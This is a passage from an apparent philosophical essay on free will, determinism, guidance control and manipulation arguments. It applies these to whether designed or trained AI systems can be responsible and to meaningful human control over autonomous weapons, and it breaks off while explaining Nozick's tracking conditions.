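List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, also rejects the simple analysis, and argues that a determined agent really could have acted differently. He distinguishes physical possibility from what he calls agential possibility. A possible history of the world specifies its complete physical state at each time. Determinism means that if two possible histories are the same up to some time t, they are the same forever. But psychology describes people more coarsely than physics does. Many different arrangements of particles count as "the officer is studying the report and has not decided". Two histories can therefore match in psychological terms up to time t and then diverge, because they already differed slightly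 in physical terms.

Suppose two physical states, a₁ and a₂, differ only in the positions of a few molecules in the officer's brain, and both amount to the same undecided state of mind. Under the laws of physics, a₁ leads to approval and a₂ leads to refusal. The officer's state of mind therefore has two possible successors, even though each physical state has only one. List argues that when people ask what someone could have done, they are asking about the psychological description. "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" is a remark about Brutus's capacities as an agent, not a claim that the whole physical history of the universe left the matter open.

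*No Easy Compatibilism* objects that the officer was in fact in state a₁, which leads only to approval, so refusal was never really available to him, even if it looked possible to a psychologist who could not see the molecules. The paper compares him to a video game player who seems to have two possible next moves, although the hidden state of the code permits only one. A player who found this out would be right to conclude that there had been no alternative. To avoid this result, List would have to stop treating the complete physical past as fixed, which amounts to rejecting line 4 of the consequence argument.

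List anticipates the objection that people seem to have alternatives only because we don't know enough physics. He answers that beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, and few people think them unreal. Every serious theory of decision-making represents people as having several options, and removing an option that someone would not have taken can still change what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another difficulty: if the officer's psychological state is compatible with both outcomes, the one that occurs may again seem to be a matter of luck. Here List distinguishes what is possible for a person from what is rational for them. Other courses were open to Martin Luther when he refused to recant, but he refused because only that fitted his convictions.

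The two sides agree about the physics but disagree about what to hold fixed when asking whether a choice was open. The critics are right if the question is whether anything in the universe left the outcome open. List's reading better fits what a court wants to know when it asks whether a defendant could have acted differently. He concedes that his defence would fail if psychology itself turned out to be deterministic, but the evidence so far is against that. Genes, upbringing, education and peer groups rarely explain more than part of the variation in how people behave, and they make a choice more or less likely without determining it. Proponents of the determinism argument who say that genes and upbringing "program" the officer therefore go beyond the evidence, and support for their claim has to come from physics.

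### Control without alternatives

Other compatibilists grant that the officer could not have refused, but deny that this matters. They draw on a case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead but would prefer Jones to do it unprompted, so he secretly makes sure he can manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Because of Black, Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith. Yet Jones seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in what happened.

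Incompatibilists ask in reply how Black can tell what Jones is about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones could still have decided differently at the last moment, so he had an alternative. Defenders of Frankfurt have designed cases in which the backup mechanism blocks every alternative without relying on a sign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, neither side has clearly won.

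Suppose a colonel is secretly ready to override the officer if the officer tries to refuse the strike. The colonel's presence changes what the officer can bring about, but not how carefully he reads the report or why he approves the strike. It seems safe to conclude, more modestly, that investigators who wanted to know whether the officer had made the decision properly would look at those two things.

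The American philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has *regulative control* over something if they can bring it about and can also refrain from doing so. *Guidance control* depends only on how the person's action actually comes about. The colonel removes the officer's regulative control over the strike but not his guidance control.

### Being caused and being controlled

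Step 2 may be attractive partly because "control" in ordinary speech often suggests somebody at the controls. If the past controls the officer, he can hardly be in control himself. Daniel Dennett, another American compatibilist, argued against this picture in *Elbow Room* (1984). He held that A controls B only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A controller therefore needs aims, and feedback about what the controlled thing is doing. Dennett's example was a spacecraft that has travelled out of range. The Earth still affects it through reflected sunlight, but the engineers on the ground have lost control because they can no longer monitor and correct its course.

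The officer controls the missile because he wants to hit a lorry and avoid a bus, watches a screen and can abort the launch. The remote past causes his decision but does not control him in this sense, because it has no aims, receives no reports about him and cannot correct him if he does something unexpected.

An incompatibilist can fairly answer that Dennett's definition doesn't affect the consequence argument, whose point was that nobody has a choice about the past or what follows from it, not that the past controls anyone. But step 2 compares the officer with a program, and by Dennett's standard programs differ greatly in how much they control. A program that prints the same word whatever happens controls nothing, while an autopilot that measures its heading and corrects it controls an aircraft. An officer with "no more control than a program" might therefore still have considerable control.

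### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of guidance control into a full theory in 1998. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on this compatibilist theory. Its central claim, as Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, is that a person has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" here is the process that actually produces the action, such as deliberation or habit. Fischer and Ravizza test the process rather than the whole person because of cases like that of Jones. With Black standing by, Jones would shoot Smith whatever reasons he had, but the deliberation that in fact led him to shoot may be sensitive to reasons.

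Fischer and Ravizza settled on a moderate standard for how sensitive the process must be to reasons, and *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why. If the process had to respond to every sufficient reason, nobody would be responsible for acting out of weakness of will. If responding to any one reason were enough, a person who responded only in some bizarre pattern would count as responsible. Fischer and Ravizza therefore set a higher standard for a person's ability to recognise reasons than for the ability to act on them.

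*Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. It requires possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to act differently, and the person recognises that reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. We would expect the buyer to recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If the buyer recognised this at $5 million but not at $6 million, and could not explain why, we would doubt that the purchase came from a process sensitive to prices at all.

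*Reactivity* is the ability to turn a recognised reason into action. It requires only one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts differently for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza justify this low threshold by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them.

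The mechanism must also be the person's own. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) takes this to mean that people see themselves as the agents of the behaviour it produces. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, people normally acquire this attitude while growing up. Children learn that their choices have effects, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and base both beliefs on evidence.

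A determined person can meet all these conditions, because they concern what a process would do if the reasons were different. Determinism implies only that the officer would approve the strike given exactly this past, including this report. A different report could still have led him to reject it. Similarly, a working smoke alarm that has hung for ten years in a smokeless kitchen may have been determined to stay silent the whole time, but it still differs from one with a dead battery because it would have sounded if there had been smoke.

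### The officer in three states

Suppose determinism is true, and the officer approves a strike on an army lorry on three different nights. Each time, the target is legitimate and the order is the same.

On Monday he deliberates normally. He compares the images with the intelligence report, checks the road for civilians and approves. If the images had shown a school bus, he would have noticed and refused. He would also have refused if they had shown two buses or an ambulance, or if he had received a message that the enemy unit had surrendered. He has guidance control because these responses form an understandable pattern, he can act on them, and he regards the decision as his.

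On Tuesday, somebody drugs his coffee. He feels alert, but he approves whatever appears on the screen. To test the process that produced this approval, we keep the drug and change the reasons. When we put a school bus on the road, he still approves. He lacks guidance control, even though his original decision happens to be correct, because he is not receptive to reasons and has never accepted this way of deciding as his own. It would be different if he had knowingly taken a mild stimulant to stay awake, because he might then have judged the images as well as he did on Monday.

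By Wednesday the drug has worn off, but a message has revived an old terror. Years ago he held back from striking a vehicle that was carrying the men who killed his friends, and now he cannot let any target go. If a school bus had appeared, he would have recognised it, known he ought to refuse, and approved the strike anyway, in tears. He can still recognise reasons to refuse (receptivity), but he can no longer act on them (reactivity). If no reason could have stopped him, he too lacks guidance control.

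The past and the laws of nature fixed all three decisions equally, so determinism cannot distinguish them. But anyone in charge of the officer would want him on duty on Monday and off duty on the other two nights. A proponent of step 2 can say that the officer is only more reliable on Monday, not more in control. But he is more reliable because he is better able to recognise reasons and act on them, and that ability is what compatibilists mean by control. Anyone who denies that he has more of it on Monday than on Tuesday must also accept that drugging an officer takes away none of his control.

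### Objections to guidance control

The theory relies heavily on the phrase "the same kind of mechanism", and critics complain that nobody has said what makes two mechanisms the same. If we describe Monday's mechanism in complete detail, including every molecule and the exact report, then it can only produce approval, and the officer isn't responding to anything. If we describe it loosely as "the officer's brain", then Tuesday's mechanism is also responsive, because the officer, with that same brain, refuses to bomb buses when sober. It seems we can reach either verdict by changing the description.

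Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no general method for choosing how to describe the process behind an action, and rely on the judgement that each action has a natural description. They exclude descriptions that include the resulting action, which rules out the most detailed ones. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio avoids the problem by giving up mechanisms. She holds that the actual causes of an action include the absence of reasons against it. On her view, the absence of a bus on the road helped cause Monday's approval but made no difference on Tuesday. The vagueness in Fischer and Ravizza's account is real, but it seems more troubling in borderline cases, such as exhaustion, than in a comparison between a sober officer and one drugged without knowing it.

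The low threshold for reactivity is easier to challenge. In 2000 the American philosopher Alfred Mele described a man with such severe agoraphobia that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run out of the house if it caught fire. Because he reacts to one reason, the theory implies that he has guidance control when he stays at home. Wednesday's officer raises the same problem if he would have held his fire on seeing his own daughter in the bus. That one exception hardly seems enough to show that he was in control when he approved the strike on the lorry.

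One reply is that an extreme reason may trigger a different mechanism. The fire gives the agoraphobic man a strength he lacks on an ordinary day, so what he does in a fire is not evidence of what he could do on the day of the wedding. This reply saves the theory but again relies on the unclear notion of sameness. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues instead that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza ask for. Fischer himself has said that the fundamentals of the theory do not depend on the claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Coates and Swenson suggest that control comes in degrees. A person has more control if the mechanism would have responded in situations quite like the actual one, and less if it would have responded only in remote ones. This seems the best repair. Wednesday's officer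 would have a little control, Monday's would have a good deal, and an army could decide how much it requires for a particular kind of decision.

Todd and Tognazzini raise another objection, about receptivity to reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours. Since his deliberation is receptive to reasons in general, he counts as responsible for the slap under the theory, although he could not have seen the one reason against it. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd pattern of recognising reasons is not understandable. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he does recognise her pain as a reason not to.

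One repair that Todd and Tognazzini consider requires the person to be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. This matters for the officer, who may be sensitive to civilian deaths everywhere except in one village, whose inhabitants he has stopped seeing as people. Many people would blame him even more for that. However much blame he deserves, he should not decide on strikes near that village, because his good judgement elsewhere does not protect the people who live there.

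All these objections concern how responsive a person must be, and revisions to the theory can answer most of them. Incompatibilists have a more basic objection about where the responsiveness came from. In principle, someone could have secretly engineered the officer's whole way of deliberating, including his sense that it is his own, so that he would approve exactly this strike. If that officer is not in control, compatibilists need to explain why an officer whose genes and upbringing made the same approval just as certain has any more control.

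## Is being determined the same as being programmed?

People who call human choices "programmed" may mean that prior causes settle the choice, that those causes skip the person's beliefs, wishes and deliberation (which philosophers call bypassing), or that another agent designed the person to serve that agent's ends. An officer whose whole way of deliberating was secretly engineered is programmed in a much stronger sense than one shaped only by genes and upbringing.

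Determinism implies only that choices have prior causes. Those causes can include the officer's own deliberation, as on Monday, when he approved the strike partly because he had checked the road and seen no civilians. They can also go back to the remote past without anyone having planned his choices. A targeting program has prior causes too, but someone designed it to serve their aims. Comparing the officer to a computer is plausible because his choices have causes, but it is alarming because it suggests that someone designed or controls him, which determinism does not imply.

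This ambiguity weakens step 2 of the determinism argument but does not refute it. A proponent can still cite brain research, which some people take to show that bypassing is normal in humans, or use a manipulation argument, which aims to prove that a determined person is no more responsible than one whose choices somebody secretly engineered.

### Does the brain decide first?

In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the experiment most often cited as evidence of bypassing. A handful of students with electrodes on their scalps flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average, the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical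 activity over the motor areas of the brain, began about 550 milliseconds before unplanned movements. The brain seemed to be preparing the movement about a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting to make it. Libet thought people could still veto the movement in the time that remained, so he did not conclude that conscious will does nothing.

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues found much earlier signs of a choice. They put 14 people in a brain scanner and let them press a button with either the left or the right hand whenever they liked. The participants used a stream of letters on a screen to report when they had decided. A computer could predict which button a person would press from patterns of activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. It could do so up to seven seconds before the reported decision, or about ten seconds before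 it once the scanner's delay was taken into account. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

That is a small advantage, and it could come from a slight preference for one hand that didn't settle the decision. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues got a stronger result by recording single nerve cells in 12 patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They could predict with more than 80 per cent accuracy that a decision to move was coming, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it.

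In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different interpretation of the readiness potential. Brain activity fluctuates all the time, and they suggested that people who may move at any moment do so when these fluctuations, added to a weak general urge to move, happen to cross a threshold. Researchers line up many such movements and average the activity before each one. Because activity is usually rising just before it crosses the threshold, the average shows a smooth build-up, even though no decision had occurred when the rise began. A mathematical model of this process reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. The team also interrupted people with clicks at random moments, and people had to press a button as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses came when activity already happened to be high, as the model predicted. On this interpretation, the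 decision occurs when activity crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time people report.

The experiments are also poor models of a decision about a strike, because participants had no reason to move now rather than later, or to press left rather than right. In a 2019 study, Uri Maoz and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking participants to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity received a large donation, and in others both received the same amount regardless. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices, but not before the ones that mattered.

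Even a clear early brain signal would not prove that the officer's deliberation was bypassed. The brain activity that precedes his awareness of a conclusion may be his weighing of the report he has read. To prove bypassing, an experimenter would have to show that he would have approved the strike whatever he believed about the vehicle. That was true on Tuesday, when somebody had drugged his coffee, and it may be partly true of tired or frightened officers. Neither determinism nor Libet's experiment gives us reason to think it is true of officers in general.

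### Why determinism can sound like bypassing

The philosophers Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray suspected that many people who think determinism removes responsibility are really thinking of bypassing. In a 2011 study, they gave each of 249 undergraduates one of several descriptions of a deterministic universe. In some, every event, including every decision, had to happen given what had happened before. In others, the universe restarted repeatedly from the same conditions under the same laws, and the same events always followed. Some versions were abstract, while others described a particular person's act.

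The students then rated whether people in that universe could have free will, be morally responsible and deserve blame. They also rated statements about bypassing, such as that people's decisions, wants or beliefs have no effect on what they do. The more students agreed with these statements, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed to people in that universe (a strong correlation, about −0.73). Most students who denied responsibility also accepted bypassing, and most who rejected bypassing thought people in a deterministic universe could be responsible.

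The descriptions did not imply that decisions have no effects, so Nahmias and Murray concluded that many of the students had misunderstood determinism. If Nahmias and Murray are right, people who find step 2 obvious may have pictured an officer whose thinking has no effect.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols challenged this conclusion in 2013. A correlation does not show which judgement comes first, so they collected new answers and statistically compared different causal explanations. Their data better fitted the reverse order, in which people first judge that determinism rules out free will and then infer that decisions have no effect. Rose and Nichols suggested that many people think a real decision has to be undetermined. To them, "decisions have no effect" may mean that a deterministic universe contains no decisions.

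On that reading, the students understood determinism but had a demanding idea of what counts as a decision. Even so, when the officer checks the road, he does something that makes the difference between striking a lorry and striking a bus, whether or not we call it deciding. Later studies by Thomas Nadelhoffer, Rose, Nichols and Wesley Buckwalter found errors in the other direction too, since many people who attribute free will in a deterministic scenario have not fully accepted that it is deterministic. Such surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether compatibilism is common sense, and they cannot show whether it is true.

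### From the neuroscientists' button to ordinary causes

Manipulation arguments do not depend on confusion about bypassing. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) sets out the philosopher Derk Pereboom's version, which has four stories in which Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. He would not have done so if they had left him alone.
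2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, so that in these circumstances he would decide to kill White.
3. No neuroscientists are involved, but Plum's community trained him to reason in this egoistic way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes led him to the same reasoning and the same decision.

In all four stories, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He responds to reasons, endorses the desire he acts on, and is not driven by an irresistible urge. Cohen, in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, treats Plum's reasoning and decision as the same in every story except for their origins.

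Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one story and the next changes whether Plum is to blame. It should not matter whether the neuroscientists manipulated him a few seconds before the murder or decades earlier, or whether a community shaped him instead. If that is right, Plum is not to blame in the ordinary deterministic world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four stories.

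In an earlier version of the button story, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment. Critics objected that this left Plum hardly an agent, so Pereboom reduced the interference to one brief push. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation still prevents Plum from exercising his own agency. If that is right, Plum is blameless for a reason that does not apply to ordinary people.

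Alfred Mele's zygote case avoids this problem because nobody interferes with a living person. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws to work out how to assemble a fertilised egg in a woman that will lead to the event. The egg grows into Ernie, a self-controlled adult who, thirty years later, deliberates and then does what Diana planned, which brings the event about. Many people judge that Ernie is not responsible. Yet his egg developed like any other, and he deliberates as well as anyone else. If they are right, it is hard to explain why someone with the same powers is responsible in a deterministic world that no goddess planned.

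Suppose Diana assembled the officer so that he would approve Monday's strike. He would still have refused if he had seen a school bus, so his judgement would protect civilians as well as an ordinary officer's does. The manipulation argument could therefore show that he is not responsible without showing that he has no more control than a program that ignores its inputs. Step 2 requires that further claim, unless it uses "control" to mean only the kind that makes people deserve blame.

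### Holding the engineered person responsible

Some compatibilists accept that Plum and Ernie may be responsible for what they do, which De Marco and Cyr call the hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt, who devised the case of Jones and Black, held that responsibility depends on whether people identify with the motives they act on, whatever caused those motives. Gary Watson saw no relevant difference between being determined by nature and being determined by someone's purpose.

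Mele's story of Sweet Sally shows why this is hard to accept. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. One night a team of psychologists erases her values and replaces them with those of Chuck, a murderer who deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values, and kills him. On Frankfurt's view she is responsible for the killing, even though she could not have seriously considered it the day before.

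Michael McKenna makes the reply less shocking by reading Pereboom's stories in reverse order. He argues that someone who starts with an open mind has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the ordinary deterministic world. If none of the changes between the stories matters, that person should keep an open mind about the Plum with the button too. McKenna and others also point out that real people sometimes change radically without planning to. Some new parents and religious converts report such changes, and we still hold them responsible.

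This reversal seems a fair answer to Pereboom, but it leaves the dispute unresolved, because an open mind about Plum is not a reason to think him responsible. A more moderate reply is that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. Patrick Todd argues that even this concession undermines compatibilism, because if Ernie deserves less blame because of his origins, so does everyone in a deterministic world, and compatibilism is then false. Other philosophers reply that compatibilists can accept a general reduction in blame. The officer would then be somewhat less blameworthy than people assume, but still responsible.

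### Finding a difference

Other compatibilists agree that the manipulated person is not responsible, but look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. De Marco and Cyr call this the soft-line reply. The most natural candidate is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacities to examine and resist new values. The psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities when they gave her new values, whereas people normally acquire values partly by thinking about them. This explains why Sally is not to blame, and it may explain why Plum is not to blame in the version with the button. But it cannot excuse Ernie, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she assembled the egg.

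Another candidate is the presence of a manipulator. On this view, which *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* calls the "manipulator hypothesis", Plum and Ernie seem blameless because somebody else has directed what they do. This fits Ernie well and separates him from people whose origins involve no such plan. The difficulty is the case of Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and happens to give her a killer's values. If she is not responsible, the reason can't be a manipulator, because there isn't one.

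A compatibilist can give different answers to different stories. Fischer, who developed the idea of guidance control, excuses the Plum in the button case because the process behind his decision was not his own. But he holds Ernie responsible, along with the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the beginning of life. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, treats this as mainly a soft-line strategy, one on which some manipulated agents are responsible and others are not. The general worry about such strategies is that a critic can always invent another manipulated person who meets the compatibilist's latest condition.

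Stephen Kearns offers compatibilists a way to avoid this contest. If manipulation itself undermines responsibility, then the manipulated person differs from an ordinary determined person in a way that matters, and Pereboom's comparison fails. If it doesn't, Pereboom should be able to show that determined people are not responsible without mentioning manipulation. Pereboom and Todd have both replied to Kearns, and a defender of Pereboom's argument can say that the manipulation only makes it easier to see a lack of control that all determined people share.

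There is some evidence against that defence. De Marco and Cyr, adapting a case of Mele's, describe Paru, who undergoes much the same change of values as Sally, but in a world where determinism is false. Right up to the moment of choice, Paru might kill one neighbour, kill the other or faint. Paru kills one of them, and many people still think Paru is not responsible. Their reaction cannot be a response to determinism, since nothing determined the choice. This suggests that tampering with someone's values disturbs us for reasons separate from determinism. The case is weaker evidence about Ernie, because philosophers have found it difficult to write an equally convincing undetermined version of his story.

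### When the engineered agent is a machine

What philosophers say about Ernie affects what they can say about AI, because engineers do build machines for their own purposes, and a machine with all of Ernie's abilities would have a history similar to his.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that such a history would prevent a robot from being responsible. Many writers say that robots lack some capacity that responsibility requires, such as consciousness or emotion, and roboticists respond by promising to build it in. Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that engineers could supply all such capacities, but they object that it matters how the robot got them. They draw on another of Mele's stories, in which a dean hires brainwashers to give Beth, a philosopher with many interests, the values of her tirelessly hard-working colleague Ann. Afterwards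 the two women think and choose alike, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is closer to what happened to Beth than to the way Ann acquired her values.

They anticipate the reply that genes and upbringing program human beings too, which is where the determinism argument begins. They answer that the kind of determination matters. Following Mele, they count a value as compelled if the agent cannot give it up and did not arrange to be unable to. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later feels uncomfortable with the killing, gives up those values and becomes a peace activist. They argue that a robot cannot give up the basic goals its designers gave it.

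Hakli and Mäkelä weaken this contrast by also saying that compulsion need not come from another agent. People have some basic motives they did not choose and can hardly get rid of, such as thirst and the fear of pain. The mercenary may have changed his life because of an aversion to suffering that he never chose either. If unchosen motives are compelled whatever their source, then people have compelled motives too. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that people can revise more of their values than robots can, but that is a difference of degree, and engineers might reduce it. In the later *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019), they reach the same conclusion about robots and argue that robots which are not moral agents cannot carry even part of the responsibility when they work with people.

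Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design is a form of covert manipulation. A design specifies a goal and the means of reaching it, so it shapes the ends the machine pursues and the options it considers. Randomness doesn't free the machine, since the designers decided to include it and chose the options it operates on. The ability to rewrite its own code doesn't free the machine either, because it evaluates any change by standards from the original design. Companies are also designed, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their human members have wills of their own.

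If the point about rewriting code rests on the regress alone, it applies to people as well. People also judge their own characters by standards they already have, and Galen Strawson used that fact to deny that anyone is ultimately responsible. To hold that people can be responsible and machines can't, Courtenage must rely on the designer's purpose. But Courtenage concedes that a very general design, such as one that gives a robot the goal of making people happy and leaves it to learn how, might be weak enough to leave room for responsibility.

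Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, tries to specify exactly when a designer's influence is too strong. The test adapts Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of an action's "causal source", the earlier factor that most reliably makes the difference to whether the action happens. An agent is not autonomous in doing something if the causal source of that action is another agent's action. Ernie fails this test because Diana is the source of what he does. Parents are not normally the source of what their child does, because conceiving a child does not reliably lead to any particular action thirty years later. The test therefore distinguishes the officer from Ernie even if determinism is true.

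It also has the awkward result that Beth would still count as autonomous if an electrical field accidentally gave her the same new values that the brainwashers did. Gudmunsen accepts this and compares it to the luck of being born in one country rather than another. Readers who think the storm excuses Natalie will want a different test.

Present AI systems fail this test, including those that learn, but a future one might pass if the source of its actions were something like evolution and not its designers. *Designing responsible agents*, a later paper by Gudmunsen, rejects the claim that being designed rules out responsibility. It argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories, although such agents would be much harder to build under some theories than others. The argument concerns what engineers could build in principle and does not imply that any existing system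 is responsible.

The main positions compare as follows. The last column concerns an imaginary AI system with all the abilities that responsibility requires.

| Position | Plum with the button | Ernie | Ordinary determined officer | AI system with the same abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: origins do not matter | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible |
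| Fischer: the process must be the agent's own | Not responsible | Can be responsible | Can be responsible | Design alone is no obstacle |
| Gudmunsen's test of 2023: no other agent may be the causal source | Not responsible | Not responsible | Can be responsible | Responsible only if its designers are not the source |
| Pereboom: factors beyond one's control must not determine the choice | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible if determined |

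Either compatibilist reply creates a problem for people who want to defend human control. If they hold Ernie responsible, they can no longer reject AI decisions just by saying that somebody designed the machine. They have to show that the machine lacks some ability the officer has, and engineers may one day give it that ability. If they excuse Ernie because of his designer, they keep a difference between people and machines, but they need an account of it that can handle cases like Natalie's. That difference would also bear only on who can be responsible, not on whether the officer is more likely than the machine to notice the bus.

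Both replies weaken the determinism argument. If design does not remove control, the officer and a sufficiently capable machine could both have it, so saying that the officer has "no more control than a program" does not show that the officer lacks control. If design does remove control, the officer has something that a designed program lacks, and step 2 is false. Only someone who accepts Pereboom's whole argument can treat the officer and the program alike by denying responsibility to both.

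### Trained rather than written

Developers train current AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, as the word "programmed" would suggest. They first train a large network on huge amounts of text and other data, which gradually adjusts its internal settings until it predicts that material well. They then train it further with feedback that reinforces some kinds of answer and discourages others. The finished model may behave in ways its developers did not intend and cannot fully explain.

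In this respect, a trained model looks more like the Plum whose community trained him to be egoistic than like Ernie, whose every action Diana foresaw. Parents and teachers also use examples, praise and correction, and they cannot be sure of the result. So anyone who thinks an ordinary upbringing leaves people responsible needs a further reason to deny that training can leave a machine responsible.

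Hakli and Mäkelä think that learning makes no difference, because a machine that learns by trial and error needs an objective before it can start, such as a reward to maximise. Its designers supply that objective, which guides everything the machine learns afterwards. A trained model does have starting points it didn't choose, but so does a baby. A stronger difference may be that developers choose the objective, the data and the feedback for their own purposes, and can keep adjusting all three until the model suits them. Parents have much less power over a child, and most hope the child will eventually question what they taught.

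The causal-source test gives a less clear answer. Gudmunsen says that designers remain the source of what a machine does under ordinary machine learning, because with a different purpose they would have built a machine that behaved differently. This is plausible for what the developers intended, but less so for a habit that appeared by accident and persisted when they tried to remove it, since their choices do not reliably control whether it occurs. Taken literally, the test might therefore treat a model as the source of its faults more than of its successes.

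However, a model does not automatically gain control when its developer loses it. A teenager who rejects his parents' values because of a blow to the head has escaped their influence without gaining any more say over his own life. The model would have a stronger claim to control if it could examine what its training gave it and change course when there was good reason to. Unpredictable behaviour is not evidence of that ability.

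## How can people control what a machine decides?

Suppose the officer no longer approves the strike himself but launches an autonomous weapon to destroy an enemy supply lorry somewhere along a stretch of road. The weapon selects the vehicle and the moment. Even if he deliberated carefully before the launch, his judgement may have no effect on what the weapon does in the air. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a theory of when someone in his position is still in control. It starts from guidance control, in which a person acts from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own, and extends it to people who act through machines.

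### Why the theory starts from compatibilism

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare theories of free will partly by what each implies about delegating decisions to machines. They describe libertarians as believing that people are responsible because they have a special power to escape the causes that influence everything else. No machine has that power, so a libertarian seems committed to saying that human responsibility disappears whenever a machine takes over a decision. Free will sceptics see no relevant difference between a human action and a natural event such as a landslide, which leaves no responsibility to preserve. Compatibilism avoids both results. It doesn't require a power that only humans have, so delegation doesn't by itself end human responsibility, but it still distinguishes human actions from natural events.

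Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume held that people act freely when their own desires cause the action and nobody coerces them. A person with a serious mental disorder can meet that standard without being responsible. So can a commander who wants a strike and presses the button with no idea what the weapon will hit. Modern compatibilists also require rational control, which such a commander lacks.

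The comparison seems unfair to libertarians, who can say that the officer freely chose to launch the weapon and is responsible for whatever he could foresee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think guidance control is a promising basis for a theory of control over machines, "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". It may look suspicious to choose a theory of free will for its convenient results, but they don't claim to have shown that compatibilism is true.

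Their choice counts against step 3 of the determinism argument, the claim that human control matters only for the sake of a kind of control that determined people lack. Their theory concerns whether the officer's reasons affect what the weapon does, and they can affect it whatever caused them. Even if a sceptic is right that blame is never fair, it doesn't follow that the officer lacks this control over the weapon.

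Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside a single person's mind. To extend their account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who argue that thinking can happen partly outside the brain, with the help of tools. If the weapon is part of the process through which the officer acts, we can test the officer and the weapon together, just as we tested the officer alone on three different nights. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking corresponds to reasons-responsiveness, and tracing to the requirement that the process be the person's own.

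### Tracking

The term "tracking" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate his idea with a tennis match. You are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and Federer is about to win when you go to the kitchen. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see him win match point and turn off the television. Later the real match resumes and Federer wins. Your belief that he is the champion is true, and you have good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

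Nozick therefore added two conditions to the requirement that a person truly believes something, *p*:

- If *p* were false, the person would not believe *p*.
- If *p* were true, the person would believe *p*.

The second condition is that the person would still believe *p* if the circumstances were somewhat different and *p* remained true, so it adds a requirement even when *p* is already true.

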